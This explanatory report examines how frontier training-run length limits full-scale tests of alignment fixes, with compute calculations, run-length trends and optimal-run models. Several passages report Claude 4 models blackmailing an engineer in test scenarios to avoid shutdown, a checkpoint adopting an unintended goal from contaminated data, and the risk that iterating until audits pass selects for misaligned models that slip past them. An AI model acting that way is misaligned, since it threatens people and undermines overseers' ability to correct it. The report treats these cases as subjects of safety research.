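# How the length of frontier training runs limits the testing of alignment fixes

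## What a training run is and why its length matters for alignment

A training run is one continuous computing job that sets the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the job uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Suppose a developer finishes such a model, finds that it misbehaves in certain situations, and suspects a batch of documents in the training data. The developer can delete the documents quickly, but has to train the model again and wait for the result to learn whether that fixes the misbehavior.

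Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025. While testing an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), its staff noticed that the model referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's published experiments. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes listed playing down animal welfare as a goal, though nobody had given it that goal. The staff traced this to about 150,000 transcripts of the experiment in the pretraining data, which lacked the prompts that explained the fiction. Instead of removing the transcripts and repeating pretraining, which would have been the direct fix, Anthropic added a small dataset later in training that taught the model to answer the experiment's prompts as an older Claude model did. This removed most but not all of the behavior. Anthropic also began tagging its published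 transcripts so that developers can keep them out of the pretraining data for future models.

The patch and the cleaned-up data are both alignment fixes, which are changes meant to stop a model from behaving in ways its developer did not intend. A full-scale test of a fix means training a frontier model with the fix included and then measuring the model's behavior. Run length, the calendar time a training run takes, matters for alignment because it limits how many full-scale tests a developer can do.

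### The stages of training

Developers train a model in several stages, usually as separate runs, with each run starting from the weights that the last one produced.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of feeding a model "I really like" and checking the probability it gave to "chocolate". After trillions of these predictions, the developer has a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues documents.

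A base model also learns to predict how characters in a text behave, including AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behavior a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role, such as an AI assistant. If much of the pretraining text about AI describes machines that deceive people, that range may lean towards deception. This is the main reason to suspect pretraining data when a finished model misbehaves.

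Continued pretraining trains an existing base model further on the same prediction task. Many developers now plan some of this training in advance as a stage called midtraining, which uses better or more specialized data. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, midtraining made up roughly the last tenth of base-model training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example conversations that contain the desired responses, so that a person can talk to it. Preference tuning often follows, using pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and a score for each complete attempt, called a rollout, determines how the weights change. Rollouts can be long. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models studied. Generating the rollouts took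 about eight times as long as the training step that used them, so the chips that update the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time.

Post-training consists of SFT, preference tuning and RL. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Developers have also traditionally used post-training to teach a model what to refuse and how to treat its users.

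Few developers publish a calendar of all this. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models that are much smaller than frontier models but go through the same stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these times for the version with 32 billion weights:

| Stage | Training material | Time and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
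| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens per run, chosen to strengthen math, code and question answering | About 1.5 days, as two parallel runs on 512 chips each |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | About 1 day on 1,024 chips |
| SFT | Example answers with written-out reasoning | About 2 days, including four parallel runs on 256 chips each |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs, spread over several days by cluster faults |
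| RL | Tasks with a score for each attempt | About 5 days, and later 21 more on 224 chips |

Apart from the later RL extension, the whole sequence took about 56 days. Pretraining took most of that time, and the team ran it once. They ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because theory is less useful there for predicting which will work.

The balance between pretraining and later training now looks different at the largest developers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. These figures measure computation rather than calendar time, and they include many runs besides those behind released models. Still, the run that a developer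 has to wait for may now be an RL run.

### Computation and calendar time

Computation and run length are easy to confuse. The relation between them is a product of four terms:

computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use this product to estimate how much computation went into models whose developers have not disclosed it. The product includes the third term because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that this term is typically 30 to 50% for large runs.

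The same page works through an example, an image model called ImageGPT. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming a share of 30%, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the computation comes to

2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That figure doesn't determine how long the run was. The run could have used 25 chips for 100 days or 2,500 chips for one day.

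The same calculation can be done for Olmo 3, at a larger scale. Its pretraining used 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for 35 days, or about 40,700 chip-days in total. If each chip were equally productive regardless of how many were used, that work would take about 80 days on 512 chips, 40 days on 1,024 and 10 days on 4,096. This assumption becomes less accurate as the number of chips grows.

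Interruptions count as well. Ettinger and colleagues measured a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, about 41% of the peak. At that pace 5.5 trillion tokens need about 32,500 chip-days, and the run used 40,700. So about a fifth of the chip time went to crashes, restarts and other slowdowns, and the share of peak speed achieved over the full calendar was nearer 33%. (Both results are calculations from the published figures.)

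A developer that has decided how much computation to use therefore still has some choice about run length, if it can get the chips. Frontier developers have both added chips and let their runs get longer. According to Epoch AI, run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

### The case for iterating

Alignment work at the large developers now proceeds much like most engineering, by trial and error. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the process that has become standard at Anthropic. Researchers form a hypothesis about the cause of a bad behavior, run experiments to test it, and try solutions until one also works on situations unlike the training data. They then apply that solution to a large-scale run and check for the expected improvement.

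Their case is the Claude 4 models, which would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team considered three explanations. Training on desirable conduct might have accidentally rewarded the behavior; the behavior might have carried over from training on other skills; or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. As for what pretraining had taught the model, Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement in which the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

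Even after the team knew what caused the misbehavior, it did not know what would fix it. The obvious fix was to train the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. To the team's surprise, this lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the team rewrote the training responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A developer with time for only one attempt would presumably have tried the obvious fix.

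Some plans for more capable systems explicitly rely on this process. *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay about the first AI systems with roughly human-expert abilities, proposes auditing a model at several points during fine-tuning with many different methods. When an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the probable cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. The hope is that the model will pass all the audits after a "reasonably small number of iterations", and that a model that does so is very likely aligned.

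There are two serious doubts about this, neither related to run length. The first, which appears in the essay itself, is that each time a developer changes the training until the warnings stop, it selects for models that pass the audits, including misaligned ones that the audits miss. The loop might be safe to repeat thousands of times with many good and varied audits, but a handful of repeats could be enough to let a bad model through if there are only two or three. The second doubt comes from critics of iteration. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay about whether a model that accepts some correction can be steered into accepting more, predicts that trial and error will quickly clear up the detectable problems and then stall before it reaches the main ones. If that is right, extra tests would add little, because the important faults would not show up in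 them. Run length matters most if tests can detect the dangerous faults and early fixes tend to fail.

### The claim, and what counts as a test

When trial and error has a deadline, the number of trials matters. *Putting up Bumpers* treats it as plausible that models able to automate much of AI research are only a couple of years off, and argues for dealing with misalignment before developers come to rely on them. The number of checks that fit into that period is roughly the time available divided by the time per check, so if each check at frontier scale takes months, developers can run only a few. The basic claim is that the length of frontier training runs leaves developers too few chances to find out whether their alignment fixes work.

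Developers do most of their testing without training a new frontier model. They can train a smaller model instead. Tice and colleagues tested a change to pretraining data by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on a different mix of text about AI. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours, or less than a day if spread evenly over the 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3. Developers can also continue training an existing model, as Kutasov and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

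Computing budgets show the same habit. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the computation spent on Olmo 3's pretraining stage and more than 91% of that spent on each post-training stage. That is about two chip-hours for every chip-hour of final pretraining, and ten or more for every chip-hour of final post-training. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the large one.

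Tests like these are fast, but they don't test the frontier model itself. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models can score no better than chance on math, code and multiple-choice questions, and a fault that depends on such abilities may not appear in a small model. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Further training of an existing model has a different weakness. It shows whether a fix can change the model's existing habits, but the result may differ from a model trained with the fix from the start.

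The claim holds only if frontier training runs have to be long, developers have no acceptable way to shorten them, and the fixes that matter cannot be tested without a run of that length. The last condition is the least obvious, since even the rewinding in *Putting up Bumpers* goes back only as far as the pretrained base model.

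## How long frontier training runs have taken

Around 2010, notable AI models took from a few hours to a few weeks to train. Epoch AI's list of training times includes an image-recognition network from 2011 that took about 4 hours and a language model from 2010 that took 21 days. The language model took that long even though it used only about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a billionth of what a large model uses today.

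In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, gives a training time of 12 hours on eight chips for the standard version. Six years later OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI has not published how long it trained the model, but leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis suggest 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the AI newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

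Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have told the public more. They tend to publish chip-hours, which give a run length once the number of chips is known. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). On about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, that comes to

30,840,000 ÷ 16,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 80 days,

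or longer if Meta used fewer chips for part of the time. The same paper gives 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the calculation gives 57 days. This agrees well with the 55 days reported in *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models.

| Model | Released | Chips | Run length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
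| Transformer (standard version) | 2017 | 8 | 12 hours | Developer's paper |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90 to 100 days | Leak |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | About 80 days | Calculated from chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 55 to 57 days | Reported, and calculated from chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | 2025 | 512, then 1,024 | 44.5 days of pretraining | Developer's paper |

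Run length varied far less than computation across Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3. Llama 3.1 took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, but its run was about 1.4 times as long because Meta used nearly eight times as many chips. Olmo 3 was a much smaller project than either and still took six weeks.

This is partly because developers have used better hardware to train larger models instead of finishing sooner. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. By that ratio, 25,000 H100s could have repeated GPT-4's three-month 2022 training run in about 32 days, and 100,000 could have done it in about 8, if the larger cluster lost no efficiency.

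### The measured trend

*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, measures how the length of training runs has changed. It covers 38 large language models from Epoch's database of notable models. Each was released after 2020, ranked among the five largest by training computation when it was published, and has an estimated training time.

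To find the growth rate, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of run length against publication date:

ln(run length) = a + b × date

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line's slope is b per year in natural log units, the yearly factor is e^b, which is 1.4 for run length. At that rate, run length doubles about every two years.

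They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 38 models at random from the original 38, with repeats allowed, and refitting the line to each sample. The middle 90% of the growth rates ran from 1.3 to 1.5 times per year. Compounded over five years, that range would make runs between 3.7 and 7.6 times as long.

The interval accounts for chance in which models are in the sample, but not for errors shared by all the estimates, which could arise in a few places.

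- **Missing models.** A model needs an estimated training time to be included. Developers that neither publish one nor suffer a leak drop out, and their runs may differ from the others.
- **Selection by size.** Choosing the models with the most computation favors long runs. This raises the typical length in the sample. Its effect on the growth rate is harder to predict.
- **Dates.** The line uses publication dates, but weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement, as Epoch AI notes in a related analysis of chips. A constant delay would leave the growth rate unchanged. A delay that grew or shrank over the years would distort it.

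Among notable models of all kinds since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base model, Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of only 1.2 a year. An earlier analysis of the largest models since 2018 found a factor of 1.53. Runs have become longer in all three samples, and the growth has been faster among the largest models than among notable models in general.

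### How much of the growth in computation came from longer runs

That earlier analysis also asked why training computation had grown so fast. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each of three components, with these median results:

- speed per chip: 1.41 times a year
- number of chips: 1.69 times a year
- training time: 1.53 times a year

These factors multiply, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Their logarithms add, and each component's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three. For training time:

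ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.425 ÷ 1.294 ≈ 33%

By the same calculation, about 41% of the growth in computation since 2018 came from using more chips and 27% from faster chips, which leaves about a third from longer runs. These shares are calculated here from the medians, whereas Epoch computed them separately for each of 500 bootstrap samples.

The three median growth rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year, but computation grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because some models have a known chip count but no known training time, and others the reverse. Among models with all three figures, the product was 4.3, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate of computation growth.

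Epoch also left out the share of peak speed that chips achieve, because it had figures for only 22 models. In those models, that share appeared to improve by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for some 7% of the growth. When Epoch restricted the analysis to the five largest models at each date instead of the ten largest, the share of growth due to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%, which leaves less for the other two components. "About a third" is therefore a reasonable summary, but a quarter would not be surprising for the very largest models.

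### Whether the trend still holds

Emberson and Edelman's data end in 2025, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published an updated trend in 2026. On the old trend, Epoch AI expected run length to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year and reach 8.6 months, its estimate of the longest run worth doing, in about May 2027. That forecast implies that a run for a model published in December 2026 would take about 7.5 months.

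The same line gives about 64 days for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and about 100 days for July 2024, when Llama 3.1 did. GPT-4 was well above the line and Llama 3.1 somewhat below it. DeepSeek-V3 took about half as long as the line gives for its date, though it used too little computation to be a fair test. (This is a rough calculation, because the forecast date is the median of many simulated crossings, not a point on a single line.)

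The best new evidence on whether leading developers now run training jobs of seven months or more is about computation. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal that developers use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to decide when to slow down. His response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes post-training and RL, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

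Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

How long 10²⁶ FLOP takes depends on the number of chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes

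10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 25,000 chips, the run takes about 117 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other totals and cluster sizes, again assuming 40% efficiency.

| H100 chips | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 35 days | 117 days | 585 days |
| 50,000 | 18 days | 59 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 9 days | 29 days | 146 days |
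| 200,000 | 4 days | 15 days | 73 days |

Chips of this generation are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trains in 8-bit could halve all these times if it achieved the same share of peak speed. RL tends to lengthen training times, since chips spend much of an RL run waiting for rollouts.

The disclosure makes seven-month pretraining runs look unlikely for most Claude models. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. A developer would have to use only about 13,000 H100s to spread that over 7.5 months. Transformer reported You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A large developer that kept an important run on 13,000 chips for most of a year would be delaying its product for no obvious gain. Runs of a few weeks to a few months seem more plausible, but this is an inference from training compute and likely cluster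 sizes, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

The total number of chips a company owns doesn't settle the question either, because the company also uses chips to answer users' requests and run experiments. Josh You told Transformer that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would probably have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

The trend may still hold for the largest models. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks they probably include Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that another commentator, Ryan Greenblatt, had earlier guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. If that is right, training it on 200,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would take nearly five months. Newer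 chips would shorten this. But after Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov roughly halved his own estimate for the smaller Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s' worth of computation to 25,000, so these guesses can be off by a factor of two or more.

Another problem with applying Epoch's trend to alignment is that the largest models are no longer always the most capable. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Kaplan's article compares GPT-4.5 with o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily with RL. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A sample of the five largest models at each date would leave out some of the models whose behavior developers most need to test. Pretraining time for those models has probably grown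 more slowly than 1.4 times a year, if at all.

### Where a run begins and ends

All these figures depend on each model having its own training run with a clear start and finish. Continued pretraining makes this doubtful. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model for 90 days and releases a product built on it. Two months later, it trains the same base model for another 30 days on new data and releases a second product. After two more months, it repeats the 30-day training with new data and releases a third.

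The third model's training time could be recorded as 30 days for the last job, 150 days for all the pretraining behind the model, or 270 days from the first day to the last. Someone compiling a database could defend any of these figures, and a trend fitted to a mixture of them would partly reflect changes in how training time was counted.

If a training run is one continuous job, the developer has done three runs, of 90, 30 and 30 days. Counting this way is more useful for testing because it separates the jobs a developer might have to repeat. If a fix changes only the data in the last job, the developer can test it on the third model in 30 days. If it changes the data in the first job, the developer must repeat that job and whatever later training it wants to keep. The recorded length of the newest run can therefore be much shorter than the time needed to retrain the model from the start.

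Computation totals have the same ambiguity. A developer could report only the FLOP used since the previous release or also include the FLOP from earlier training that the model builds on, and the second total might be several times the first.

Some developers of open models say when they have continued an earlier model's pretraining. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audit the documentation of open models, including releases of this kind, and warn against treating successive versions as comparable generations. For the leading closed developers, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in late 2026, and Nesov infers from them that both companies are probably doing continued pretraining. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, not a model pretrained from scratch, and that Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier checkpoint of the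 run that led to Opus 5.5. Neither company has confirmed these guesses.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's data, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. This would be expected if all three came from the same base model, or from very similar ones, and improved through later training, although separate pretraining runs could also have ended at the same loss. If the three releases did share one pretraining run, counting releases would overstate how often Anthropic could test a change to its pretraining data.

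### What developers do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish when the training runs for their leading models started and stopped, how many chips each run used, what share of peak speed the chips achieved, or which earlier checkpoint, if any, the run started from. These facts would settle most questions about how long the runs took. Even the type of chip is often unknown. Epoch AI could identify it for only 64 of 88 frontier models in its analysis of chip lifespans.

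Companies usually disclose only an upper limit or a comparison. In a correction quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan's statement in December 2026 similarly gave an upper limit for most models, and Nesov still had to guess which models were below it and which number format the FLOP referred to.

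Open-weight developers have become a less reliable source too. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 open models, or groups of models released together, against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining details. Only two met the criterion for development time, and only two met the criterion for computation used in the final training run. The criteria are strict, and some reports that gave chip-hours still failed because they didn't give enough detail about the method or the stages included. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, scores fell 11 times and rose 6 times.

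DeepSeek's third-generation model has one of the clearest run lengths available. DeepSeek's first three entries in the audit each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. The last was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of two models released in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger one matches leading closed models on many measures, so a full account of its training would be particularly useful.

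Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced its Kimi K3 model in 2026. The company said training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, measured as improvement per unit of computation, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the training run was shorter, because Moonshot could have used the gain to finish sooner or to train a better model in the same time.

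## The longest run worth doing

A developer that wants to finish a model by a certain date can start training now or wait. Waiting brings better chips and training methods, but leaves less time to use them. If chips and methods improve quickly, a run that starts early and goes on for years will produce a worse model than one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues used this argument in *The longest training run* (2022) to work out how long a run can sensibly be. Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months comes from a later version of their model.

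### When to start

The simplest version has a fixed budget, a deadline T and steadily improving chips. The measure of improvement is hardware price-performance, the computation that a dollar's worth of chips can do in a given time. It grows exponentially at a rate g:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

The developer waits until time S, spends its whole budget on the best chips available, and runs them until T. Each dollar then buys this much computation:

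F(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start raises e^(gS) and lowers T − S. The best starting time is where the derivative is zero:

dF/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best run length is one divided by the growth rate, g, whatever the budget and the deadline. A short delay improves the chips in proportion to g and uses up a share of the remaining time in proportion to 1/(T − S), where T is the deadline and S is the start date. The developer gains more from waiting than it loses as long as the remaining time is longer than 1/g.

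Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. This gives a growth rate g of about 0.281 a year, so the best run length is 1 ÷ 0.281 ≈ 3.6 years.

Suppose the deadline is six years away, and count what a dollar's worth of today's chips does in a year as one unit. A developer that starts now gets 6 units per dollar. If it waits 2.4 years, the chips are about twice as good, and running them for the remaining 3.6 years gives about 7.1 units. If it waits five years, the chips are four times as good, but it has only one year left and gets 4.1 units. (These figures are calculated here from the formula.)

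### Growing budgets, better methods and extra chips

Developers who wait to start a training run can benefit from larger budgets and better knowledge of how to train, as well as better chips. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given result. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) describes a convenient measure of it called effective compute, the amount of computation that would have given the same performance without the improvements. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods that halve the computation needed, its effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

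When several things grow exponentially, their rates add, and the best length is one divided by the total. Sevilla and colleagues used these rates:

- hardware price-performance: 0.28 a year, or a factor of 1.3
- budgets: 1.03 a year, or a factor of 2.8
- algorithmic progress: 0.54 a year, or a factor of 1.7

The computation used for large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, and the budget rate is that growth minus the part due to better hardware. The rate of algorithmic progress comes from a 44-fold improvement over seven years in computer vision. With the hardware, budget and algorithmic rates, in that order, the best length is 1 ÷ (0.28 + 1.03 + 0.54) ≈ 0.54 years, or 6.5 months.

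| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |

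Adding chips during the run makes a large difference when budgets are growing. A developer that can't do so has to buy everything at the start. Money that arrives later does nothing for the current model, so there is a strong reason to hold off until the budget is bigger. A developer that can add chips spends what it has at the start and puts later money into new chips as it comes in. Its total computation is

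F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, for u from S to T,

where I(t) is the money available by time t and I′(t) is the rate at which new money arrives. The first term is the work done by the initial chips and the second is the work done by chips bought afterwards.

If this developer starts a day later, it still buys the same chips at the same time with the money that arrives during that day, so that money gives it no reason to wait. In the derivative, the benefit of a larger initial budget exactly cancels the loss of later purchases. The only remaining reason to wait is that hardware improves, so the best length goes back to 3.6 years.

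Better methods are harder to add halfway through a run, because a developer may have to settle most of its training recipe at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their article in which all three things improve and the developer can add chips, but the recipe stays fixed. They credit the case to Sebastian DeLorenzo. Solving its equation numerically gives a longest worthwhile run of 10.2 months.

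That is shorter than the 1.2 years when only hardware and algorithms improve, even though the developer no longer needs to wait for money. With a fast-growing budget, most of the chips arrive late in the run, so the early months contribute little. By starting later, the developer loses little computation and can use a better training recipe for the whole run.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

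In 2025 Epoch AI updated the version with hardware and algorithms. It put algorithmic progress at 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 6, and hardware price-performance at 1.35 times a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, the limit lies between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Run length would reach the limit around May 2027, but that date is even less certain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

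Epoch left budgets out because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. It kept hardware in because developers still have to decide, each time they buy chips, whether to wait for better ones. But the case added in 2026 shows that growing budgets can shorten the best length even when developers can add chips midway. By this report's calculations, putting Epoch's 2025 rates into the equation for that case gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6 if budgets grow 2.8 times a year, as in 2022, and about 7.5 months if they grow only 1.7 times a year. If the old trend in run length had continued, frontier runs would have reached 6.6 months around August 2026.

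Algorithmic progress matters most. It makes up nearly four fifths of the combined rate in the 2025 update, and Sevilla and colleagues had already called it the biggest uncertainty in their model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that agree quite well. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4, and a study of the prices of open models arrived at about 3.

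A recent experiment gives a much lower number. Researchers trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 (1.51 a year) and better recipes by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). The two yearly factors multiply to about 1.9. But when the researchers compared the oldest recipe and data directly with the newest, the improvement was only a factor of 1.57 a year.

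At the other end, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The next table shows the best run length for each figure, calculated here with the formula from Epoch's update and with hardware progress kept at 1.35 times a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Small models, data and recipe changed together | 16 months |
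| 1.9 times | Small models, separate gains multiplied | 13 months |
| 2.8 times | Halving every 8 months | 9.0 months |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's 2025 update | 8.6 months |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 7.1 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 months |

The figures from small models are probably too low for frontier training. The largest of those models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and some methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a design might save about 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP but give a fourfold improvement at 10²⁵. The experiment also covered only pretraining, using public recipes and data. Its results are a useful warning that the usual estimate of 3 times a year might not hold everywhere,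 but a large developer's decision about whether to wait depends on progress at its own scale.

Progress seems to have sped up. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

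If algorithmic progress became twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would go from 3 times a year to 9, and the longest run worth doing would fall to about 4.8 months. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, which would put the longest run anywhere from 8 months down to about 3.4. The run lengths are this report's rough calculations, and they assume that faster improvement on benchmarks means equally faster algorithmic progress. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

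### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data appear to show a much larger acceleration. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that came next, so lower is better.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that later models have gone below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, since e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40. At a loss of 0.8, the probability is about 45%.

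*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of these data, fits two connected straight lines to loss against release date. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had set aside for testing. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

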